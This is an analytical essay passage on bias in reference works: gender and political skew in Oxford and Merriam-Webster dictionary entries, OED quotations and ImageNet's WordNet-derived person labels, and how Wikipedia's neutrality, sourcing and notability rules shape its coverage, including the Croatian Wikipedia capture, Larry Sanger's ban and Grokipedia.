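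This is a good defence of whatever the evidence forces editors to print. Several public disputes have been about choices that it left open.

In January 2016, the anthropologist Michael Oman-Reagan noticed that the Oxford dictionary on a MacBook illustrated "rabid", in the sense of fanatical, with "a rabid feminist". In *One is a woman, so that's encouraging too*, Pettini (2021) lists other examples that Oman-Reagan found, including "a nagging wife" under "nagging" and "She still does all the housework" under "housework".

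In the linguistics forum post *Sexism and, perhaps, prescriptivism in English*, Richard (2016) reports that "rabid feminist", "rabid anti-royalist" and "rabid right-wing" each appear only once in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word sample of British English. These counts show that people do write "rabid feminist", but they are too low to show which phrase is typical. Oxford had to record the fanatical sense of "rabid" because people use it, but it didn't have to illustrate that sense with feminists. Katherine Connor Martin of Oxford Dictionaries conceded this, according to Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, calling the phrase "a poorly chosen example" and suggesting "rabid fan" or "rabid extremist" instead.

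The dispute over "woman" involved both kinds of choice. In June 2019, Maria Beatrice Giovanardi started a petition against the entry in the Oxford Dictionary of English and the synonyms in its companion thesaurus, which included "bitch". The petition gathered more than 34,000 signatures, according to *Oxford English Dictionary changes definition of ‘woman’ after complaints* (Coleman, 2020). An open letter quoted by the Taipei Times (2020) objected that "bitch" is a dehumanising insult, not a synonym. The same dictionary associated "man" with bravery and toughness.

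Martin replied for Oxford Languages that two entries can be parallel only if people use the two words in parallel ways. People speak of "womanly" curves and wiles but of "manly" handshakes and jawlines, and they call a piece in a board game a man but not a woman. Entries that record these differences are accurate, and making them parallel would misrepresent how people use English.

Oxford nevertheless revised the entry in 2020. Newser's *Dictionary Changes Its Definition of 'Woman'* (2020) reports that one definition became "a person's wife, girlfriend, or female lover" instead of a man's. This made the entry more accurate, since women have wives and girlfriends too. Oxford kept "bitch" but labeled it "offensive", as a descriptivist would recommend.

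Other changes had less to do with accuracy. Oxford told CNN that it had added examples and phrases showing women "in a positive and active manner" (Zdanowicz, 2020, *Oxford dictionaries change 'sexist' and outdated definitions of the word 'woman'*). A large corpus contains many flattering and unflattering sentences about women, and counting them can't show that an editor should prefer the flattering ones. Oxford's preference was a moral choice, as the petition's demand had been. According to The Irish Times, the signatories wanted Oxford to remove every phrase and definition that patronised women, which would have meant leaving out things that people say.

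People disagreed about what "racism" means. Sokolowski told GBH (2020), a public broadcaster in Boston, that such words are hard to define because the ideas are abstract. Merriam-Webster's entry, quoted in Mental Floss' *Merriam-Webster Is Updating Its Definition of Racism to Emphasize Systemic Prejudice*, covered both a belief in the superiority of one race and "a political or social system founded on racism". In May 2020 Kennedy Mitchum, a recent graduate, wrote to the editors that the entry was inadequate. Lall (2020) reports in *America’s most trusted dictionary will redefine racism* that Mitchum had met people who pointed to the dictionary to prove their case. One of the editors agreed that leaving out the systemic side "promotes a certain viewpoint in itself".

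Many people used "racism" to mean a system as well as a belief, so Merriam-Webster had to cover both meanings. Its old entry already did so briefly, and the editors rewrote it to give the systemic oppression of a racial group its own definition. Usage did not determine how much space each meaning should get, and any division of the space helps one side of the argument, so the editor's remark applies to the new entry as well.

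The entry for "marriage" shows how dividing a word into senses can express a norm. In 2003, Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary added a second sense for same-sex couples, united "in a relationship like that of a traditional marriage". Opponents of same-sex marriage complained that the dictionary had taken sides. The editors could hardly ignore the usage, because newspapers constantly used the word that way, including in reports of what opponents said. But they could have written one sense instead of two. Defining the second sense by its likeness to the first made opposite-sex marriage the default. Merriam-Webster later replaced both senses with a single definition that mentions neither sex.

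By its own account, Oxford Languages does more than describe usage. It says its work is "driven solely by evidence" of real usage, but also that its editors update or remove definitions and examples that repeat prejudiced statements. After complaints from Brazil, they reviewed two Portuguese entries. They rewrote the definition of *patroa* (a female boss) because it no longer matched how speakers used the word. They found that the definition of *mulher-solteira* (literally "single woman") was still accurate for some regions, but stopped displaying it because its presentation was misleading.

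### Men and women in the examples

Each of those disputes concerned one or two entries. Pettini looked for a broader pattern by checking 45 occupations in the online Oxford Dictionary of English in 2021, after the revision. According to British workforce figures, 15 of the occupations were held mostly by men, 15 mostly by women, and 15 about equally by both.

None of the 45 definitions mentioned a sex, which agrees well with An and colleagues' count of Oxford definitions. Of the main examples under the definitions, 38 were neutral, four mentioned a man and three a woman. Readers could also open a longer list of sentences from a corpus of web text. Of these 735 sentences, 79 percent were neutral, 14 percent referred to men and 7 percent to women.

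The table compares these extra examples with the workforce. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

| Occupations | Examples with men | Examples with women | Men's share of gendered examples | Men's share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 19% | 2% | 90% | 95–99% |
| About half and half | 15% | 6% | 71% | 48–51% |
| Mostly women | 6% | 17% | 26% | 2–15% |

Compared with today's workforce, the examples overrepresent men in the second and third groups and slightly overrepresent women in the first. The lecturer was a man in 38 percent of the examples about lecturers and a woman in 5 percent, although women held half of the teaching jobs in that category. The only example with a female lecturer was "One of the lecturers in the department is a woman, so that's encouraging too."

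Pettini concludes that the dictionary reflects how society sees men's and women's work. The balanced occupations show that it doesn't reflect the workforce. It may reflect the web text or the editors' preferences in choosing sentences, and researchers would need to count the same words in the corpus to tell these apart.

Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger compared how German novels, popular magazines and newspapers use the words for "man" and "woman". They argue that the choice of corpus affects how a dictionary portrays men and women.

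Using a program instead of a lexicographer doesn't avoid the problem either. Čarapić (2025) examined the entries for "woman", "man", "young woman" and "young man" in a Serbian thesaurus generated from word embeddings, and found gender bias throughout them. The bias was deeper than earlier studies of embeddings had suggested.

### Whose sentences the OED quotes

The OED prints dated quotations under each sense, and its editors base the definitions on them. Williams studied the quotations taken from books published after 1700 and printed with an author's name. There were 720,000 of these in the first edition, 990,000 in the second and 1.41 million in the version online in June 2022. Researchers could determine the author's gender for at least 97 percent of them.

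The table compares the online version with the Library of Congress catalogue, adjusted to the same spread of dates. The science figures are calculated from the gap, which Williams gives in points and as a proportion.

| Quotations | By women, OED | By women, library books |
|---|---|---|
| All, from books of 1700–1950 | 8% | 13% |
| Added since the 1989 edition, from books of 1950–2022 | 24% | 29% |
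| … of these, literature | 31% | 40% |
| … of these, science, medicine and technology | about 19% | about 28% |

The OED quotes women less often than their share of published books would predict, and the gap remains in quotations that its recent editors chose. Women's share is lower still in specialist vocabulary. Among recently added quotations that date from 1950 or later, women wrote 27 percent of those for senses with no subject category, but 21 percent of those for senses that have one. Men wrote at least 60 percent of these quotations in about nine in ten of the dictionary's narrowest subject categories (335 in all). Women reached that level in only ten, including needlework, lace, ballet and knitting.

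Even a dictionary that matched the library exactly would take only 13 percent of its older quotations from women, so the library is not a neutral standard. John Considine, a historian of dictionaries, has argued that lexicographers were never supposed to provide a representative sample. Williams finds this too sweeping. If women used a word in different settings or with different connotations, leaving out their sentences could change how editors divide and define its senses. "Sisterhood" seems to be an example, but nobody has counted how many definitions would change.

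A single reader can have a large effect on which writers a dictionary quotes. Marghanita Laski, a novelist and critic, sent the second supplement well over 100,000 citations, many from novels by women and from old books on cookery and gardening. Women wrote just over a quarter of the quotations that the supplement added from the 25 years up to 1820, compared with 7 percent of the books from those years in HathiTrust, a large digital library. Williams attributes the difference almost entirely to Laski.

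Laski also spent a few hours reading one issue of a London newspaper from 1785 and found about seventy words that the OED lacked or had dated too late, mostly in the advertisements. Many had to do with clothes, food and the household. The supplement printed 19 of the citations. The words had been in print for nearly two centuries, but earlier readers had not looked for them there or had not thought them worth sending in.

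### From WordNet's people to ImageNet's labels

Some lexicographers' choices have passed directly into machine learning. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building WordNet by hand in 1985. In 2009, the makers of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, used WordNet's nouns as their list of categories. For each category, they downloaded pictures from search engines and paid workers to check them against WordNet's definition. This produced about 14 million images in some 22,000 categories, including 2,832 kinds of people.

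The makers knew that WordNet contained insults, so they dropped every category whose gloss included the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". A slur that WordNet's editors hadn't marked with one of these words could still become a label for photographs of people.

For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, whose team included two of ImageNet's creators, had 12 graduate students review all 2,832 categories. The students judged 1,593 of them, or 56 percent, unsafe. Of these, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could offend depending on how someone applied them (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

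The sensitive categories included "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", words no one would want to remove from a dictionary. But using a program to label a stranger's photograph "orphan" makes a claim about that person, which defining the word does not. The count also reflects a cautious standard, because the students were told to flag a category if they could think of any reason not to include it.

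Most of the remaining 1,239 categories were also unsuitable, because they were hard to picture. Workers rated how easily each one brought a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 158 scored 4 or more. A photograph can't show, for example, that someone is a philanthropist. Yang and colleagues also found that the pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

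Even WordNet's division of words into senses caused trouble. It lists two senses of "bridegroom", a man who has recently married and a man taking part in his own wedding. A program trained to sort the photographs got only 40 percent of one group right, mainly because it confused the two senses.

Yang and colleagues planned to delete the unsafe categories along with their 600,040 images, but the final cut was larger. ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 categories of people, which left 130. The update did not affect the 1,000 categories that most researchers used, because only three of those were people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

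### What definitions can and cannot supply

Pettini's counts support the main argument for dictionaries, that a definition can leave out the associations a word has in running text. For the same 45 occupations, the definitions never mentioned a sex, while the gendered sentences from the web were about men twice as often as about women. Dictionary labels also identify slurs explicitly, which running text seldom does because people who use a slur rarely explain that it is one. Dictionaries also cover rare words well, since the OED in principle needs only a few printed uses to include a word. A word that a model might meet only twice in a corpus can still have a full explanation there.

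Because the threshold for inclusion is so low, the number of entries on a subject doesn't show how often people talk about it. Williams counted 6,119 senses labelled as heraldry and 89 labelled as knitting in the OED's second edition. A model also can't learn from a definition of "nurse" how often "she" follows the word.

Definitions also lack context. A short definition and an example or two can't show how a word's tone changes between friends and strangers, or which other words people tend to use with it. The web dictionary that Pettini studied offered about twenty extra sentences for each sense, enough to illustrate a meaning but far too few to learn its patterns of use.

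Dictionaries add new words and meanings late because editors wait for evidence that they will last. Editors can change online entries at any time, but print editions take much longer. Emily Brewster of Merriam-Webster told Word Smarts that the Collegiate Dictionary used to get a new edition every ten years, but the eleventh came out in 2003 and the twelfth in 2025. Old definitions can also remain online. In June 2022, more than twenty years into a complete revision of the OED, the editors still had 131,500 entries to revise, so the current text mixes recent definitions with some from the Victorian first edition.

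## How far Wikipedia's neutrality policy produces neutral text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors may add only what a reliable source has already published, so an article's neutrality depends on newspapers, books and journals, and on which of these the editors trust.

### The rules

Five rules do most of the work.

| Rule | What editors must do | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral point of view | represent the significant published views fairly, without taking sides | which views are significant |
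| Verifiability | add only material that readers can check in a published source | whether the source supports the sentence |
| Reliable sources | use publishers with a reputation for checking facts | which publishers deserve that reputation |
| Due weight | give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources | how to measure prominence |
| Notability | create an article only if independent sources cover the subject in detail | how much coverage is enough |

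The neutrality policy also governs wording. Editors should attribute an opinion to whoever holds it, state an uncontested fact plainly, and treat a claim as an opinion if reliable sources conflict on it. The policy's due weight rule excludes the views of tiny minorities from general articles, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. Editors are supposed to weigh a view by its prominence in reliable sources, not by how common it is among the public or among themselves.

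Wikipedia therefore counts an article as neutral if its balance of views matches the balance in reliable sources, even if those sources are partisan. Wikipedia's verifiability policy states that many of them "are not neutral" and describes the editor's job as summarising them. Matching the balance in sources is the kind of stated standard that the third view requires. An article can meet it fully and still differ from public opinion or, if the sources are wrong, from the truth.

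Wikipedia's notability guideline determines which subjects get articles. Editors presume that a subject merits an article if reliable, independent sources have covered it in detail, and they generally expect more than one such source. Press releases and autobiographies don't count. In the guideline's words, Wikipedia is a "lagging indicator", because a subject must first get attention elsewhere. If newspapers ignored a chemist in 1960, an editor today may have nothing to cite.

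### How a skew in the sources gets through

Suppose that a scientific field has 400 women and 600 men. Independent sources have covered 10 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men in detail. Wikipedia's editors have then written articles about 60 percent of the eligible women and 80 percent of the eligible men. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
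| Scientists in the field | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Covered in detail by independent sources | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| Subject of a Wikipedia article | 24 | 96 | 20% |

The ratio of women's to men's articles is the product of three ratios, for the field, the sources and the editors:

(400 / 600) × (0.10 / 0.20) × (0.60 / 0.80) = 0.25

The fall in women's share from 40 to 25 percent comes from the sources. Editors can't reverse it without breaking their own rules, because the missing women have too little coverage to qualify for articles. Only the fall from 25 to 20 percent is due to the editors. Counting the finished articles shows that 20 percent are about women, but not how much of the gap arose at each stage.

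The choice of reliable sources can also shift the balance of views within an article. Suppose that 60 outlets support a policy and 40 oppose it, and that editors accept 50 of the supporters and 10 of the opponents as reliable. Even an editor who applies the due weight rule with perfect fairness will then give supporters about 83 percent of the space instead of 60. Readers may still be better off if the excluded outlets often get facts wrong.

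Wikipedia's ratings of American news outlets lean left. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, a critical essay from the online publication Pirate Wires, lists The Guardian, HuffPost and the socialist magazine Jacobin among the outlets that editors rate as reliable. Editors rate The Federalist and Fox News's coverage of politics and science as generally unreliable, and they have put the Daily Mail, The Daily Caller and Newsmax in a stricter category, "deprecated". They also restrict some left-wing outlets, including Daily Kos and CounterPunch, but Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) agrees with critics that they restrict far more right-wing ones.

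Wikipedia's two founders disagree about why it restricts more right-leaning outlets than left-leaning ones. Jimmy Wales told Reason that the right has more low-quality outlets and suggested that wealthy conservatives fund better ones. Larry Sanger, who left the project early on and became one of its main critics, thinks the cause is political and that editors only pretend not to see it. Counting restricted outlets can't show who is right, because the imbalance is consistent with both explanations. That would require measuring how often each outlet gets facts wrong, without relying on Wikipedia's ratings, and checking whether editors treat equally inaccurate outlets alike.

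### One article from sourcing to dispute

Editors can accept the same rules and disagree about the result, as they did over the article "Gaza genocide", which covers Israel's conduct in the war in Gaza. They began with an article on allegations of genocide and gathered statements by governments, United Nations bodies, human rights organisations and scholars. In July 2024, after a long discussion, they dropped "allegations" from the title.

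By November 2025, the article stated as fact, in Wikipedia's own voice, that Israel's actions were genocide. Wilmot (2026) reports in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that when CNN's Walter Isaacson asked Wales about the article, Wales called it "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a long time". The day before, on the article's discussion page, Wales had proposed that it instead say that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

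Wales has no special authority over articles, and other editors were unimpressed. One told him to "show your homework". According to Wilmot, the editors were angry partly because they had spent so much time weighing the evidence.

Both sides can cite the neutrality policy. Wales's proposal follows the rule against stating seriously contested claims as facts. The defenders can cite the rule against presenting established facts as opinions, and the verifiability policy, which treats academic publications as usually the most reliable sources on subjects such as history. Whether the claim is seriously contested depends on whose disagreement counts. An editor who gives governments and courts as much weight as scholars will find that it is, while one who relies mainly on academic specialists may find enough agreement to state the claim as fact. Under the due weight rule, editors should follow the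 prominence of each view in reliable sources, but the rule doesn't provide a scale for weighing a government's denial against a journal article.

### Who does the editing

The rules leave so much to judgement that it matters who applies them. Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, studied 80 English Wikipedia articles, half on controversial political or cultural topics and half on uncontroversial ones, over the period from January 2021 to March 2025. They recorded what the articles' most active editors had made public about themselves, which gave 800 article-editor pairs.

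In 14.2 percent of the pairs, the editor publicly identified as female. Among pairs where the editor's location was available, 67.9 percent involved an editor in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. An editor who was active on several articles counts several times, so these are shares of influential activity, not of people. Many editors keep their sex and location private. If women do so more often than men, for instance to avoid harassment, 14.2 percent is too low.

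The figure for women is nonetheless close to what other methods have found. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has surveyed editors repeatedly since 2011, and women have mostly made up about 9 to 15 percent of those who answered. Surveys can also mislead, since people who answer may differ from those who don't.

An unrepresentative group of editors can still write balanced articles. A man can write a good article about a woman chemist, and the rules are partly meant to make the writer's identity irrelevant. But volunteers choose their own subjects, and no rule requires anyone to write a missing article, so the editors' interests can affect what Wikipedia covers even if every sentence is fair. Researchers have to examine the articles to find out whether they do.

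### Which women get an article

About one in five biographies on English Wikipedia are about women. The share was a little over 15 percent in 2014, and volunteers have since raised it by organising events and projects to write the missing articles. The figure can't be used to measure editors' bias, because Wikipedia also covers the kings, generals and bishops of earlier centuries, and because sources cover recent women less thoroughly than recent men.

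In *Ms. Categorized* (2021), Francesca Tripodi studied how Wikipedia's editors contribute to the gender imbalance in its biographies. Any editor can nominate an article for deletion because they think its subject isn't notable, and others then debate whether to keep it. Tripodi combined interviews and observation with data on these nominations. Women were the subjects of less than 19 percent of the biographies but a larger share of those nominated for deletion, and editors often questioned the notability of women who met the criteria.

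This design isolates a decision that editors make themselves, which is an advantage over counting biographies. However, new articles attract more scrutiny than old ones, and biographies of women are newer on average. In the sample from *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2022), articles about women were on average about 18 months newer than comparable articles about men. Some of the extra nominations could therefore be due to the articles' age. A stricter test would compare nominations of men's and women's biographies created in the same month, about people with similar coverage.

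### Comparing biographies of similar people

Editors may write an article differently because of who the person is. Comparing all articles about women with all articles about men is not a reliable test of this, because the two groups do different jobs. Earlier studies found that words such as "footballer" and "league" were the most typical of men's biographies. Field and colleagues point out that more of the footballers on Wikipedia are men, so this doesn't mean editors leave out women's football careers.

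Field and colleagues therefore compared each person with a similar one. They took 444,045 English articles about living people from March 2020 and used the categories that editors attach to each article, such as "American short story writers". A program matched each woman with the man whose categories were most similar. Sharing a rare category counted for more than sharing a common one like "Living people". The program also adjusted for the number of categories each person had, because a simple count of shared categories favours people with many, who tend to have longer articles too. The researchers discarded any pair with fewer than two categories in common.

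They checked the method on groups where they expected no bias, such as people from a single narrow category (American football players from Pennsylvania, for example). A good method should find a comparison group whose articles look similar, and theirs did this best overall among the six they tried.

Matching reversed some of the results. The table gives average article lengths in words for three groups of Americans.

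| Group | Group, all articles | Comparison, all articles | Group, matched | Comparison, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
| Asian American | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

All three groups seem to get significantly longer articles than other Americans before matching, but after matching the only significant difference is that Asian Americans get shorter ones. An unmatched average can mislead if a group contains more people from occupations that attract long articles, because the group's articles may then be longer on average even though no one in it gets a longer article than a colleague in the same occupation.

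Whiteness is an unstated default in Wikipedia's category system, just as femaleness is in the word "nurse". Field and colleagues wanted to use white Americans as a comparison group but could not find them through categories, because editors rarely record that someone is white. Barack Obama, for example, was in "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush was in "Governors of Texas". The researchers therefore compared each group with people who had no racial label. When they checked by hand, about 90 percent of these people were white.

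Field and colleagues analysed 64,828 matched pairs of articles about women and men, treating transgender and non-binary people as separate groups. The women's articles averaged 669 words and the men's 792. The women's articles were also available in fewer languages, 5.4 on average compared with 6.1. Earlier studies had mostly found that women's articles were longer. Matching may explain the reversal, but Field and colleagues also left out unfinished articles and people who had died, and Wikipedia had changed since the earlier studies.

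They suggest that more attention from editors could close the gap, since articles about women had also received fewer edits, averaging 126 against 147 for men. But the articles about women were also newer, with an average age of 111 months against 129. Dividing average edits by average age gives about 1.14 edits a month for both groups, so the articles about women may have fewer edits only because they are newer.

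Before matching, the words most typical of women's articles included "husband", while sports terms filled much of the men's list. After matching, "wife" appeared on the men's list too. This weakens the inference from the earlier lists that only women's biographies dwell on marriage, although it doesn't show that men's and women's biographies mention it equally often.

Other differences remained. Sections headed "Personal Life" took up 8.5 percent of the average article about a non-binary person and 2.7 percent of the matched articles about men. For transgender women, the figures were 7.3 and 1.9 percent. Many of these sections focus on gender identity, which Field and colleagues see as a possible sign of "othering", or treating a group as outside the norm. But if newspapers wrote at length about the person's gender, due weight would require editors to do so too, and the study did not compare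 the articles with their sources.

Field and colleagues came closest to isolating the editors' part by comparing articles about the same pairs of people across languages. For 912 pairs with articles in both English and Spanish, the Spanish articles about African Americans averaged 660 words, and those about their matches averaged 824. In English, the African Americans' articles were slightly longer, but the difference wasn't significant. Because the people are the same in both languages, their careers can't explain the gap in Spanish. The cause could be the editors or the sources available in Spanish, but in either case, editors could fill the gap by translating material from the English articles.

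All these comparisons leave out people without an article, so they can't directly detect a higher bar for inclusion. There is an indirect sign of one in the German Wikipedia. African Americans were less likely than their matches to have a German article (29.9 percent against 31.8), but those who did had longer English articles than their matches. This may be because only the more prominent African Americans got a German article.

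### Political slant

Editors can follow a neutrality policy more easily on chemistry than on politics. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) cites a 2005 comparison by the journal *Nature* that found Wikipedia about as accurate on average as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Equally accurate encyclopedias can still differ in political slant, and the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu then asked whether these two did.

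In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on the same political topics. They counted an article as leaning towards a party if it used more of the phrases that party favoured in speeches in the US Congress, such as the Republicans' "death tax" or the Democrats' "estate tax". Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's, and were more slanted overall when the direction of the slant was ignored. However, they were also longer, and per word the two encyclopedias hardly differed. The difference between paired articles was smaller when the Wikipedia article had gone through more revisions.

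That last finding supports the idea that many editors correct each other. But Greenstein and Zhu's earlier work suggests that most articles kept roughly the slant they started with, and that Wikipedia as a whole became more balanced mainly because people added new articles that leaned the other way. Heavily revised articles also tend to be about famous subjects, which may have better sources. So the correlation with revisions doesn't prove that revising an article makes it neutral.

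The measure also has limits. A phrase can reflect a topic as much as a party, so an article on a Republican bill will repeat the bill's vocabulary. A score of zero means an even mixture of the two parties' language, which is a poor standard for most subjects outside American politics. An article can also use balanced phrases while omitting one side's main argument.

In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the computer scientist David Rozado used a language model to label how positively or negatively Wikipedia's text mentions political figures and institutions. According to AllSides' *Wikipedia Is Biased against Conservatives* (2024), he found that conservative figures and organisations were treated more negatively than liberal ones. Rozado called the tendency mild to moderate. It appeared for American presidents, members of Congress, governors and journalists,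 but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

The exceptions are evidence against a uniform hostility to the right. A bigger problem is that Rozado did not match similar people, as Field and colleagues did. If one politician went to prison and another didn't, a fair article about the first will contain more negative sentences. To separate slant from events, one could match politicians by what happened to them, or compare each article with the sources it cites. An article more negative than its sources would violate Wikipedia's policy. If the article and its sources were equally negative, the editors would have followed the policy, and critics would have to object to the choice of sources instead. The labelling model may also have a political slant.

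Based on these studies, English Wikipedia's coverage of American politics probably leans modestly left of centre, at least when measured against an even balance between the parties. The studies don't show how much of this lean comes from editors breaking the rules and how much from the sources that the rules favour.

### Where few editors are watching

The policy depends on someone noticing a slanted sentence and having the patience to fix it. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, wrote in Techdirt's *Wikipedia stories* in July 2026 that its most popular articles are informative and comprehensive but second-tier ones don't get consistent attention. Gustafson had recently repaired bias and disinformation in articles on subjects including AI regulation, Balkan politicians and wealthy businessmen outside the United States. Many of the articles Gustafson fixes flatter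 their subjects. Studies of left-right bias would miss this kind of slant, since a businessman's publicist may have no interest in party politics.

Most other language editions of Wikipedia have fewer editors than the English one. Baker and colleagues included 20 Arabic articles for comparison and found that these had less editing, fewer reversals of other people's edits and less active discussion than the English ones. On English Wikipedia, they found that controversial articles had more reversals and conflict than uncontroversial ones, and that a small group of editors sometimes dominated the debate. A lack of conflict could therefore mean either that editors agree because the text is fair or that nobody is there to object.

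Wikipedia's neutrality policy did not keep Croatian Wikipedia neutral while a small group of nationalist administrators controlled it for about a decade, until 2020. Administrators are volunteers with extra powers, such as blocking other users, and this group used those powers against editors who disagreed. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an outside assessment it had commissioned. The assessor found that the group had slanted articles on the Second World War and the wars of the 1990s. Its members played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia from 1941 to 1945, and used euphemisms to describe the Jasenovac concentration camp. Some of them also used several accounts each to win votes.

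The Croatian edition had a neutrality policy throughout. The group's power came from deciding which sources counted as reliable and who could edit, and readers could not easily tell from an article that the group had driven out its critics. Croatian speakers could compare the edition with those in Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian, which they can largely understand, and Croatian newspapers began to report on the problem in 2013. Other editors still took about seven more years to remove the group's leaders from power.

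The case shows that neutral rules can produce propaganda when the people who enforce them agree with each other. It doesn't follow that English Wikipedia has been captured too, because a small group would find it much harder to silence a community of that size.

### Larry Sanger's proposals

Sanger believes that something similar has happened to English Wikipedia. His *Revive the original neutrality policy*, one of nine "theses" on reforming the site, contrasts the present rule with a draft from January 2002, under which editors should represent all sides of a dispute fairly and "not make an article state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The policy has since come to emphasize proportion and reliable sources. According to the Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?*, editors began to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas in August 2005 and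 were quoting the BBC's warning against "false balance" by August 2011.

Sanger argues that applying the newer terms requires Wikipedia to take sides in advance, because people with different worldviews disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable. He calls the side that Wikipedia takes "GASP", for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. Under his proposal, articles could not take a position on contentious political or religious questions, even if one position dominates universities and the press.

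Sanger accepts that neutrality is relative to a range of views. For example, an encyclopedia of American politics can take the right to own guns for granted, but an encyclopedia of British politics can't. He also accepts that no encyclopedia can cover every view, because the world has many cranks. Editors following the old policy would therefore still have to decide which views to leave out. Sanger would have them include a much wider range than Wikipedia does, which could make articles fairer to religious believers and conservatives.

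Sanger chose his examples, so they can show that biased articles exist but not how common they are. One of the stronger examples is an article about gangs that had sexually abused girls in Rotherham and other towns, which for four months was titled "Grooming gang moral panic in the United Kingdom". By calling the subject a moral panic, Wikipedia took a side on a disputed question, and Sanger says editors changed the title only after UnHerd and GB News had reported on it. The original title seems to violate both the present neutrality policy and the old one.

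Sanger objects to a Wikipedia article that said in June 2025 that no evidence supported a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19. He maintains that mainstream scientists consider a leak highly plausible. If he is right, the article misrepresented its sources, and editors could correct it without changing any rule.

Sanger treats the statement that Donald Trump made many false or misleading claims as the opinion of Trump's opponents, because Trump and many of his supporters would deny it. But people can check Trump's claims one by one. If a denial were enough to turn a checkable fact into an opinion, any sufficiently popular politician could stop Wikipedia from stating unwelcome facts in its own voice. This is the main weakness of Sanger's rule, and the present policy avoids it by trusting sources that check facts. But when those sources share a mistake, the present policy gives little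 protection to readers who distrust them.

Danielle Shapiro makes the same charge in a City Journal article, which appears on RealClearPolitics as *Wikipedia's War on Neutrality* (2026). She faults a new history of the encyclopedia for ignoring its "well-documented progressive bias". Rozado's and Greenstein and Zhu's results give some support to the claim of progressive bias, but the bias they found is weaker than the word "war" suggests.

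### Why editors barred Sanger

In 2026 Sanger tried to put the proposals into practice by starting a WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who work on a shared concern. While editors were debating whether to recognise the group, he posted a link to the discussion for some 91,000 followers on X, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Wikipedia forbids canvassing, which means selectively inviting people likely to take one's side.

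Editors banned Sanger on June 22. In *An exclusive club* (2026), an article in the volunteers' newspaper The Signpost, Bri, Smallbones and colleagues quote the administrator who closed the discussion, who found a clear consensus that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. The administrator also noted that many editors were worried about calls for "outing", or exposing anonymous editors' identities. Sanger has long wanted administrators to identify themselves, Dariusz Jemielniak notes in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Wikipedia Founder Is Barred From Editing Articles on the Site* (2026). Editors consider this dangerous because some governments have jailed people for editing.

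Ban discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but an administrator imposed the ban early. It was lifted, and a second administrator restored it after the 72 hours had passed. Some editors had suggested milder measures, such as keeping Sanger out of policy discussions, but none won enough support. In the comments on The Signpost's report, one editor argued that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough, and that the others had punished Sanger for what they feared might happen. Another replied that they had voted for a ban because Sanger was making credible threats to the project and its editors.

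Sanger told 404 Media that Wikipedia had become "mob-rule anarchy", with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. He went further in *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, writing that a small clique of ideologically motivated bullies had captured it. Gustafson answers that the draft WikiProject was not itself an offence and that the ban on canvassing protects open debate. When people argue on Wikipedia, anyone can check their past edits for bias or conflicts of interest, but nobody can do this for a crowd that arrives from another site. Gustafson thinks the existing rules already allow balanced articles, and that writing them requires careful research.

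Sanger could be right that Wikipedia's articles lean left even if he broke the canvassing rule. But the ban bears on the defence that any reader can challenge a slanted sentence. A reader with a good source can still challenge a single sentence, but someone who wants to change which sources count has to persuade the editors who apply the current rules, and can't bring in like-minded outsiders to help.

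### Grokipedia as an alternative

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* compares Wikipedia with Facebook, which in 2016 faced accusations that the human editors of its list of trending topics were biased against conservatives. Facebook dismissed the editors, and conspiracy theories filled the list. Nobody can dismiss Wikipedia's volunteers, so its opponents have started competitors with their own rules about what counts as a fact.

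Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but much of their text closely followed Wikipedia's. The two differed more on elected officials and controversial topics than on other subjects. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which publishes conspiracy theories, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum.

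Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's ratings has the same weakness as using Wikipedia's sentences as the baseline in BOLD, because it treats any bias in the ratings as neutral. Triedman and Mantzarlis reduced this problem by also using outside researchers' quality ratings, which led to the same conclusion. The four language models that rated articles from both encyclopedias for political slant in 2026 also rated Grokipedia as more slanted. The evidence therefore favours Wikipedia over Grokipedia, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia is neutral.

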